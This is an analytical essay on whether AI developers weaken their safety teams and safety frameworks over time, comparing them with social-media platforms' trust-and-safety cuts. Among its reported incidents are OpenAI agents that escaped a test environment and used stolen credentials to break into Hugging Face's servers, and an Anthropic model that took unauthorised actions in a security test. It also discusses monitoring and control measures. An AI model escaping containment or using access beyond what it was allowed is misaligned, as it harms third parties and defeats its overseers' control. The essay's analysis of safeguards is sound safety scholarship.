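Musk cut Twitter's safety staff, ran xAI and publicly promoted the feature, so the effects of joint ownership can't be separated from those of his own preferences in this case. Other large AI companies competed for the same users but typically kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people, which suggests that his preferences mattered a good deal. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Post that other companies were starting to loosen those limits as they tried to show growth. Meta and Google also own both social platforms and AI models. If one of them launched a similar feature over its safety team's objections, Musk's preferences would be a less convincing explanation.

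The case is also an imperfect example of safeguard erosion, because X dismissed safety engineers it already had, whereas xAI seems never to have hired many. The Verge Today reported that it was unclear whether xAI had a safety team when Grok came out. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer that has built a large safety team will later cut it. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abuse and protect children. SpaceX has not said how many it hired.

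## Safety teams and safety thresholds at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

xAI had few safety staff to lose when Grok filled X with sexualised images. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had built larger safety teams, so they are a better test of whether AI developers keep the safeguards they already have.

The changes to safety teams at AI developers were of different kinds, though news reports often treat every departure as a retreat from safety. A company can eliminate jobs in a layoff, move people or responsibilities in a reorganisation, or dismiss an employee, whereas a resignation is the employee's decision. A developer can also change a safety threshold, meaning what it must do before it trains or releases a dangerous model, without changing its staff.

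A change clearly weakens a safeguard if it drops a requirement on the developer or causes a barrier to miss more. By that standard, the two threshold changes weakened safeguards, at least on paper. The effects of most staffing changes are unknown.

| Date | Event | Kind | Known effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft cuts its Ethics and Society team | Layoff | One form of product advice ended, though other teams may have replaced it |
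| May 2024 | The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team leave, and the team dissolves | Resignation, then reorganisation | Fewer people researching control of future models |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI, which disbands the AGI Readiness team | Resignation, then reorganisation | Less internal policy advice |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework | Changed threshold | Weaker on persuasion, with a new exception linked to rivals' releases |
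| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Reorganisation | None known |
| February 2026 | Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy | Changed threshold | Weaker, because Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merges its safety and research groups, and its head of safety leaves | Reorganisation and departure | None known |
| July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI reportedly ends its Preparedness team | Reorganisation | None known |
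| About 1 October 2026 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Dismissal | Possibly less contact with outside auditors |
| October 2026 | David Robinson quits OpenAI | Resignation | None known |

### Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 as part of a much larger round of layoffs. Duffy reported that, according to former members, the team's job had been to help product staff apply the company's responsible AI principles. According to Platformer, the team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022.

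Microsoft replied that it still had "hundreds of people" working on these issues, including new teams that had grown significantly. This may well be true, so the layoff did not necessarily end Microsoft's safety work. But Microsoft did not say how many of those people advised designers during product development, which matters because a large team that writes policy can't easily replace a small one that works alongside engineers.

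### Resignations at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

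Fortune also reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. If so, OpenAI had weakened this research before the team's leaders resigned, and the missing computing power is better evidence of eroding safeguards than the resignations are.

More people left that summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight others who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. Most of those who left had studied future systems rather than run ChatGPT's filters, so their departure was unlikely to make ChatGPT less safe straight away. Any damage would come later, when OpenAI had more powerful models and fewer ideas for controlling them. Schulman and Leike both joined Anthropic,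 so the industry did not lose their expertise.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. The team worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for more capable AI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI disbanded that team too. According to Gizmodo, Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, and OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

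The same month, Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, resigned over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig expected commercial pressure to gradually weaken those promises. She did not allege that OpenAI had already broken them.

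A list of departures can be misleading because people leave every part of a fast-growing company. Robinson wrote in October 2026 that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, which suggests that few people at the company had been there long. Outsiders can't establish that safety staff were leaving unusually fast unless OpenAI publishes turnover rates for safety and other teams. Still, several of these people gave safety-related reasons for leaving, and those reasons deserve more weight than the number of departures.

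### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was putting its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

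The merger could help, because safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model can influence it before it is finished. But it gives one executive responsibility for both research progress and the checks that slow it down, so pressure on that person could cause those checks to fail together.

The merger did not obviously change who could stop a launch. The Decoder explained in 2025 that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient but management makes the final decision, which was already a weakness before the merger. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about eleven weeks after the merger, OpenAI shelved a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, so a bad result could still stop a product, at least in that case.

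### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported both accounts and found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

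Both sides describe senior staff who are each responsible for a particular kind of risk, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

Who does the team's old work matters more. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks and combining the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Specialists can do most of the testing separately, but someone still has to consider the results together, because a model might be worrying in several areas without crossing the threshold in any one of them.

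OpenAI continued at least its cybersecurity testing. On 7 August, about a week after the reported breakup, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI was still checking its models for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show whether anyone was still combining the results.

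### Three dismissals and two accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

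OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not say what they were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

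The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She added that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

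In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information to the press about an AI model design that is harder to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside cooperation during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models easy to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers.

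Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its written rules, while the researchers may have been doing what colleagues had always done. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, particularly about how to get around its security, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether any breaches justified dismissal. The dates and wording of the policies would help outsiders judge, since a rule OpenAI wrote after Korbak's conversations with METR would be a poor reason to dismiss him for having them.

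METR had already published a detailed report in late August, so the dismissals can't have stopped it. But the dismissals could still make the remaining staff more cautious with outside auditors, even if OpenAI never intended that. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the dismissals will have done less damage than the researchers fear.

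### Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He praised his former colleagues but thought the company was rushing from launch to launch and not taking enough care.

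OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

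Trial and error is reasonable when mistakes are small and a company can undo them. One critic of OpenAI's safety policy wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that misuse of a model on the company's own servers was relatively low-stakes, because OpenAI would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened and could withdraw the model.

The Hugging Face break-in, which Robinson cited in his essay, is a good counterexample to the argument for trial and error. It happened during an internal test, so there was no public release to withdraw, and the victim was another company. The argument also fails for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

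Robinson's analogy with nuclear power is imperfect, though. Reactor designers understand the physics and can calculate how the main components might fail, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. AI developers can copy the nuclear industry's backups, slower planning and strict limits on what one mistake can affect, but they can't yet predict what a new model will do. That uncertainty is a reason for wider safety margins, which supports Robinson's conclusion.

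OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

### OpenAI's thresholds before and after 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking the model's safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the score was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the score was high or lower.

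The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards are applied. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

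Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium". The report is right about the direction of the change but exaggerates its size, because the old score measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels measure capability before safeguards. The old rules already allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium.

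The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model protect few people if criminals can use another. The drawback is that it ties OpenAI's standards to those of a less careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could in principle lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective. Its promise not to increase the overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI would be the one judging whether the drop increased that risk.

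The clause therefore weakened OpenAI's commitment on paper, but OpenAI did not rely on it when releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections because of the model's abilities.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. The old version had rated a model critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe harm and that it could deal with the problem through other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond to some kinds of persuasion but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from testing for it. The change clearly weakened the framework, because a high persuasion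 score could no longer block a release.

In other respects the revision may have been an improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had set stronger requirements for reducing risks and given clearer guidance on how to evaluate and disclose them. Experts were split, but several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of some of the safeguards against misuse but found it unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity looked extremely high, though sixteen months later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

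Astra also showed a practical problem with the threshold. OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, but it learned that Astra might be Critical by testing a model it had already partly trained. A developer that waits for a test result before tightening security may tighten it too late.

OpenAI has less freedom to change its policy than it did in 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They can still weaken it, but they must publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

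### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, regardless of what other developers did.

The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic separated the steps it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

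Anthropic's argument is similar to the one for OpenAI's clause and has the same weakness. Several developers could each refuse to stop because the others haven't, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models from the new reports than they did from the old policy, but reports can't prevent the release of a dangerous model, and the revision weakened the most important commitment.

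Six months later, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one incident, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic was still willing to pause after dropping the promise, but it chose when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders no longer had a written standard by which to judge either decision.

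### What OpenAI paused

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause on the day it was announced, and OpenAI's own pages confirm it.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later. The pause held up OpenAI's work, but it was short and came after the company's models had already broken into another company.

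The lasting changes probably matter more. Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and internal test in which a model could use tools such as a web browser. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation.

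OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By OpenAI's own account, people still decide whether to pause, although Nolan describes the pause as automatic. If both steps took the full time allowed, an hour could pass before anyone stopped the model.

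The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Spending that much on monitoring is much better evidence of OpenAI's commitment than a statement that it takes safety seriously. The percentage is measured against the monitored models' computing rather than all of OpenAI's, so it can't be compared directly with the 20% the company promised the Superalignment team.

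Anthropic built a tool that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Starting in April, before the July incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, a reorganisation that strengthened a safeguard.

OpenAI has also delayed releases when there was no comparable emergency. In July 2025, it postponed a model that anyone could download so that it could run more safety tests. Altman said the company could not take such a model back once it was public, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model the following month. The delay and the Astra version it shelved in 2026 are decent evidence that its release tests still affected what it launched.

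The new monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak and colleagues warn that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing, and they quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying much the same. OpenAI could therefore spend more on monitoring, cover more of its models' work and still catch less. Korbak had been looking for the cause of this decline in reliability in Astra-class models when OpenAI dismissed him.

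Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, rather than left to each company to decide. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter. Under such a system, a developer could slow down without falling behind its competitors. The risk of falling behind was Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause alone.

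## How far the platform record predicts what AI developers will do

The cuts at Twitter, Meta and other platforms suggest a simple argument that AI developers will weaken their safeguards too:

1. One budget and one leadership stand behind every safeguard layer at a platform, so a single decision can weaken all of them.
2. Other people bear most of the cost of the harm that the platform misses.
3. The platform controls the measurements that would show the harm growing.
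4. AI developers share these features.

If all this is right, AI developers will let their safeguards erode once keeping them becomes expensive or unpopular.

The first three premises explain why a platform can cut its safeguards, but not why it would want to. All three were true of Facebook between 2016 and 2021, when it was rapidly adding safety staff. It was only later that money became tighter, control of the federal government changed and Twitter got a new owner. So even if every premise is true, the argument predicts that safeguards will last as long as the people running the company want them, not that they will steadily decline. It also predicts that outsiders will have little power to keep those people from changing their minds.

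### Whether the premises hold for AI developers

A single leadership team controls most of an AI developer's safeguards. At OpenAI, for example, one executive now oversees both research and safety. But other companies control some safeguards. Vykhrest (2025) points out in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that developers make general-purpose models and other businesses turn them into products. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model can add its own filter, which will keep working even if the developer lays off its safety staff.

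Splitting responsibility this way doesn't always help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that divided responsibility can support good checks when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when no one is responsible for something important. For example, the bank may assume the developer has tested for a problem that the developer has left to the bank. The bank's filter also doesn't cover people who use the developer's own app, or a model that misbehaves before release.

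AI developers may face more legal liability for their mistakes than platforms do. Carozza and Nossel, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (2025) that legal experts largely agree chatbots will not get the protection that Section 230 gives platforms.

Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech or whether its maker is liable for it as a product. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI team, discusses the case of a mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment shielded its model's responses. The two sides settled in early 2026, so no higher court ruled on either question.

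Liability works best when victims know which product hurt them, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Liability also does less to prevent the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay at most $100 billion, a developer that cares only about its own losses would ignore four fifths of the damage. Damage on that scale is plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

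The premise about measurement applies even more strongly to AI developers than to platforms. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that a conversation with a chatbot, unlike a post on X, is visible only to the user and the company. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, sees AI companies repeating the platforms' pattern of testing their own products and asking for trust. The main laws on AI testing, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, don't change this much. According to Belli, the developer still chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour, runs the test and publishes the result, and no one else has to confirm it.

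Outsiders do have one advantage, since they can question a chatbot themselves. In Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at McGill University tested four widely used chatbot products, including ChatGPT, against the categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. Such a test can show whether a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, but not how many people receive one, which is what prevalence measures on a platform. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models this way.

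### How shared failures defeat layered safeguards

Developers can reply that they don't rely on any single safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* illustrates the appeal of layering safeguards with the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion tries.

A real chatbot has fewer layers. Suppose it has four, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the layers are independent, the share that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows how that share changes if the layers are not independent.

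| Assumption | Dangerous requests that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers, each missing 10% | 1 |
| One cause, such as a budget cut, doubles every miss rate to 20% | 16 |
| Miss rates stay at 10%, but there is a 1% chance that all four layers are down together | About 100 |
| The same 1% chance, after the developer halves every miss rate to 5% | About 100 |
| Miss rates of 10%, after the developer cuts the chance of a joint outage to 0.1% | About 11 |

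The budget cut doubles all four miss rates, so 16 times as many requests get through. The joint outage is much worse. On average, 100 of the 10,000 requests arrive while no layer is working, and only one of the other 9,900 gets through. Halving every layer's miss rate would therefore barely change the total.

A 1% chance of a joint outage does not seem pessimistic. It amounts to less than four days a year, whereas X's safeguards against Grok's sexualised images failed together for at least two weeks, or about 4% of a year.

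Reliability engineers have long allowed for this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. In the example, each layer fails 10% of the time, so a beta factor of 10% is enough to produce the 1% chance of a joint failure.

Layers can also fail together without any outage, because some requests are hard for all of them to catch. If one dangerous request in ten is disguised, and each layer misses 55% of the disguised requests but only 5% of the rest, each layer still misses 10% overall. But about 92 dangerous requests in 10,000 get past all four layers, nearly all of them disguised. A developer that measured each layer separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect one to get through.

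Experiments support this explanation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a study by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the study with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found that many failed on the same inputs.

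AI safeguards seem to behave the same way. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven defences around one language model, in which failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs. This is probably mainly because some harmful behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association it measured to how hard each behaviour was to elicit without any defences. The rest might come from how the researchers built or graded their test.

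These experiments show that the layers were not independent. A management decision that weakens them all would be an additional reason for them to fail together. None of the experiments involved a budget cut or a change of leadership, so we can't use them to estimate how often a company's decisions disable several layers at once.

### Where AI developers differ from platforms

Twitter's advertisers could protect their brands without protecting its users. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to choose a reliable one, because its own customers see the model's answers. Forum AI cites a tribunal case that Air Canada lost after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

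But business customers will probably protect the safeguards they benefit from and be indifferent to the rest, because a model can be reliable without being safe. An airline wants correct answers about refunds. It gains nothing directly if the model refuses to help a stranger design a weapon, and it may complain if an overcautious classifier blocks harmless questions. A safety worker quoted by Jackson thought platforms would always need moderation because Coca-Cola would not advertise next to a white supremacist's post. Advertisers did leave X, but some came back, and Meta's share price reached a record high after it loosened its rules.

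Platform classifiers need regular retraining, but refusal training stays in the model after the people who did it have left. Forum AI argues in its essay that developers should put most of their safety effort into training, so that the model shows good judgment by default and output filters are needed only for rare failures.

This makes sudden cuts less dangerous than they were at Twitter, but only until the next model, which needs its own safety training. The developer can then change what it teaches, as xAI did with sexual material. Users also keep finding new ways around the training of models already in use. If a developer takes the essay's advice and neglects its other safeguards, one bad training decision will do more harm.

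**Staff with leverage.** AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so their employers have reason to listen to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just because they want the job.

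Staff can also go public, and an AI researcher who resigns can reach a larger audience than any moderator who left Twitter did. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Facebook's staff once had leverage too. Jackson writes that in 2020 Zuckerberg told President Trump "I have a staff problem", meaning that employees were pressing him to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later the job market had weakened and Facebook had laid many of them off. AI researchers could lose their leverage in the same way, and perhaps sooner, because AI is doing a growing share of the work of building AI. Even now, being scarce doesn't protect all of them, as OpenAI showed when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

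**Rarer and larger harms.** Abuse on a platform happens every day, so a company that cuts trust and safety too deeply gets complaints within weeks. The worst harms from AI may happen once or never. Suppose a developer's safety cuts double the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The chance of going five years without one falls only from 95% to 90%. If none happened in that time, the executives would probably conclude that they had been right to make the cuts.

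The size of the possible harm also gives AI developers a reason to keep safeguards, because executives, governments and the public take it more seriously than insults on social media. Near misses add to the pressure. OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI still paused training and paid for much more monitoring. A developer that has no near misses, or doesn't notice them, doesn't get this warning.

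**Competition.** Someone who leaves X leaves their followers behind, whereas a business can switch AI models fairly easily. Being slower or stricter than competitors is therefore riskier for an AI developer. Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and argues that companies racing for customers and investors shouldn't regulate themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have already cited competitors to justify weaker commitments.

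Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not mean going without money.

The effect of these differences depends on the kind of harm. Customers and courts give developers fairly good reasons to prevent a chatbot from misleading a passenger or endangering a child. They give developers much less reason to spend heavily on preventing a disaster that may never happen, and competition makes that spending harder to defend. Predictions based on the platform record may therefore underestimate AI developers' everyday safeguards and overestimate their safeguards against catastrophe.

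### What other writers make of the comparison

Many writers who compare AI with social media worry about late regulation rather than staff cuts. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (March 2024) drew the parallel. A former Twitter and Meta employee who dealt with governments for both companies wrote in Fortune (2025) that the platforms were already too big and too essential by the time anyone tried to regulate them.

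Forum AI's essay compares the AI industry today to social media in around 2010. That comparison is more hopeful than it sounds, at least for the next few years, because Facebook hired most of its moderators after 2010. OpenAI and Anthropic's response to the July 2026 incidents looks more like Facebook after 2016 than Twitter after 2022.

If the pattern repeats, it may do so much faster. Vykhrest notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI created and dissolved its Superalignment team within a year, so some of the retreat has already happened during the build-up.

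Other writers accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, attacked a proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. He wrote that platforms' trust and safety teams had censored conservatives, and that "unfireable EA minders" would do the same to AI more subtly. "EA" is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes this case at greater length and names people who have worked on both online speech and AI.

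On this view, the platforms' cuts were a correction, and weaker safety teams at AI developers would be good news. The objection has some merit where safeguards cover political opinions, since a chatbot that millions of people consult could influence them more than a moderator who deletes a post. It applies much less to tests for cyberattacks or weapons, because these don't restrict political opinions. Such tests make up most of what frontier safety frameworks cover.

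The Foundation also complains that investors in AI companies fund some of the groups that assess those companies. The concern is reasonable regardless of the Foundation's politics, and supporters of independent evaluation share it.

### Predictions that could fail

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing quickly, so neither has faced the pressure to cut costs that Twitter did in 2022. The best test of whether AI developers will follow the platforms will come when a developer with a large safety staff faces that pressure. The predictions below are for a developer that lays off at least a tenth of its workforce.

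| Function | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside advice | The developer dissolves its expert councils or fills them with less independent members | The councils keep their members and role for a year after the layoffs |
| Policy staff | They lose a larger share of their jobs than the company as a whole | They lose the same share or less |
| Engineers who build safety tools | They lose a larger share of their jobs than other engineers | They lose the same share or less |
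| Smaller languages | Safeguards get worse in these languages than in English | The gap stays the same or narrows over the next two models |
| Data access | Outside researchers get less access, or pay more for it | Access stays the same or widens, including after an unflattering report |

The first two predictions have the best support. Twitter and Twitch both disbanded their expert councils, and Twitter cut most of its policy staff. Duffy reported in 2023 that Twitter had eliminated teams working on public policy and human rights, and that Twitch's layoffs had included people who worked on responsible AI. None of these teams removed posts or answered reports, so users wouldn't have immediately noticed the cuts.

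OpenAI's council on mental health would be easy to disband. Carozza and Nossel note that its advice is non-binding, and that all but one of its members are based in North America, although people use OpenAI's products in more than 150 countries.

The platforms' record is better evidence of which functions shrink most than of which are cut first. Twitter laid off engineers before it closed its advisory council, and Twitch kept its council through several rounds of layoffs. If an AI developer cut its engineers before its advisers, that would match the order at Twitter and would not refute the prediction.

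The prediction about engineers is the least certain. Twitter cut its safety engineers deeply, but Snap cut only contractors, and Meta favoured engineers over other staff. Anthropic has been moving engineers into security. If an AI developer protected its safety engineers during a layoff, Twitter's cuts would look like an exception caused by its owner.

The language prediction may also fail, for a more encouraging reason. X covered fewer EU languages as it cut moderators, but a language model can work in many languages without a separate team for each. Outsiders could check this prediction without the company's help by putting the same 1,000 dangerous requests to each new model in English, Swahili and Bengali, and publishing how many it refuses in each language.

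An early test of outside access may come in 2027. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If Apollo publishes serious criticism and OpenAI then renews the arrangement on the same or better terms, the comparison with X will look weaker. We will learn much less from a renewal that follows a favourable report.

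Even if all five predictions came true, that would not show that people were less safe. A developer might, for example, drop an advisory council that had given poor advice. Showing that safeguards had eroded would also require evidence that the models were causing more harm or that the remaining safeguards were failing more often.

### Making developers report their staffing

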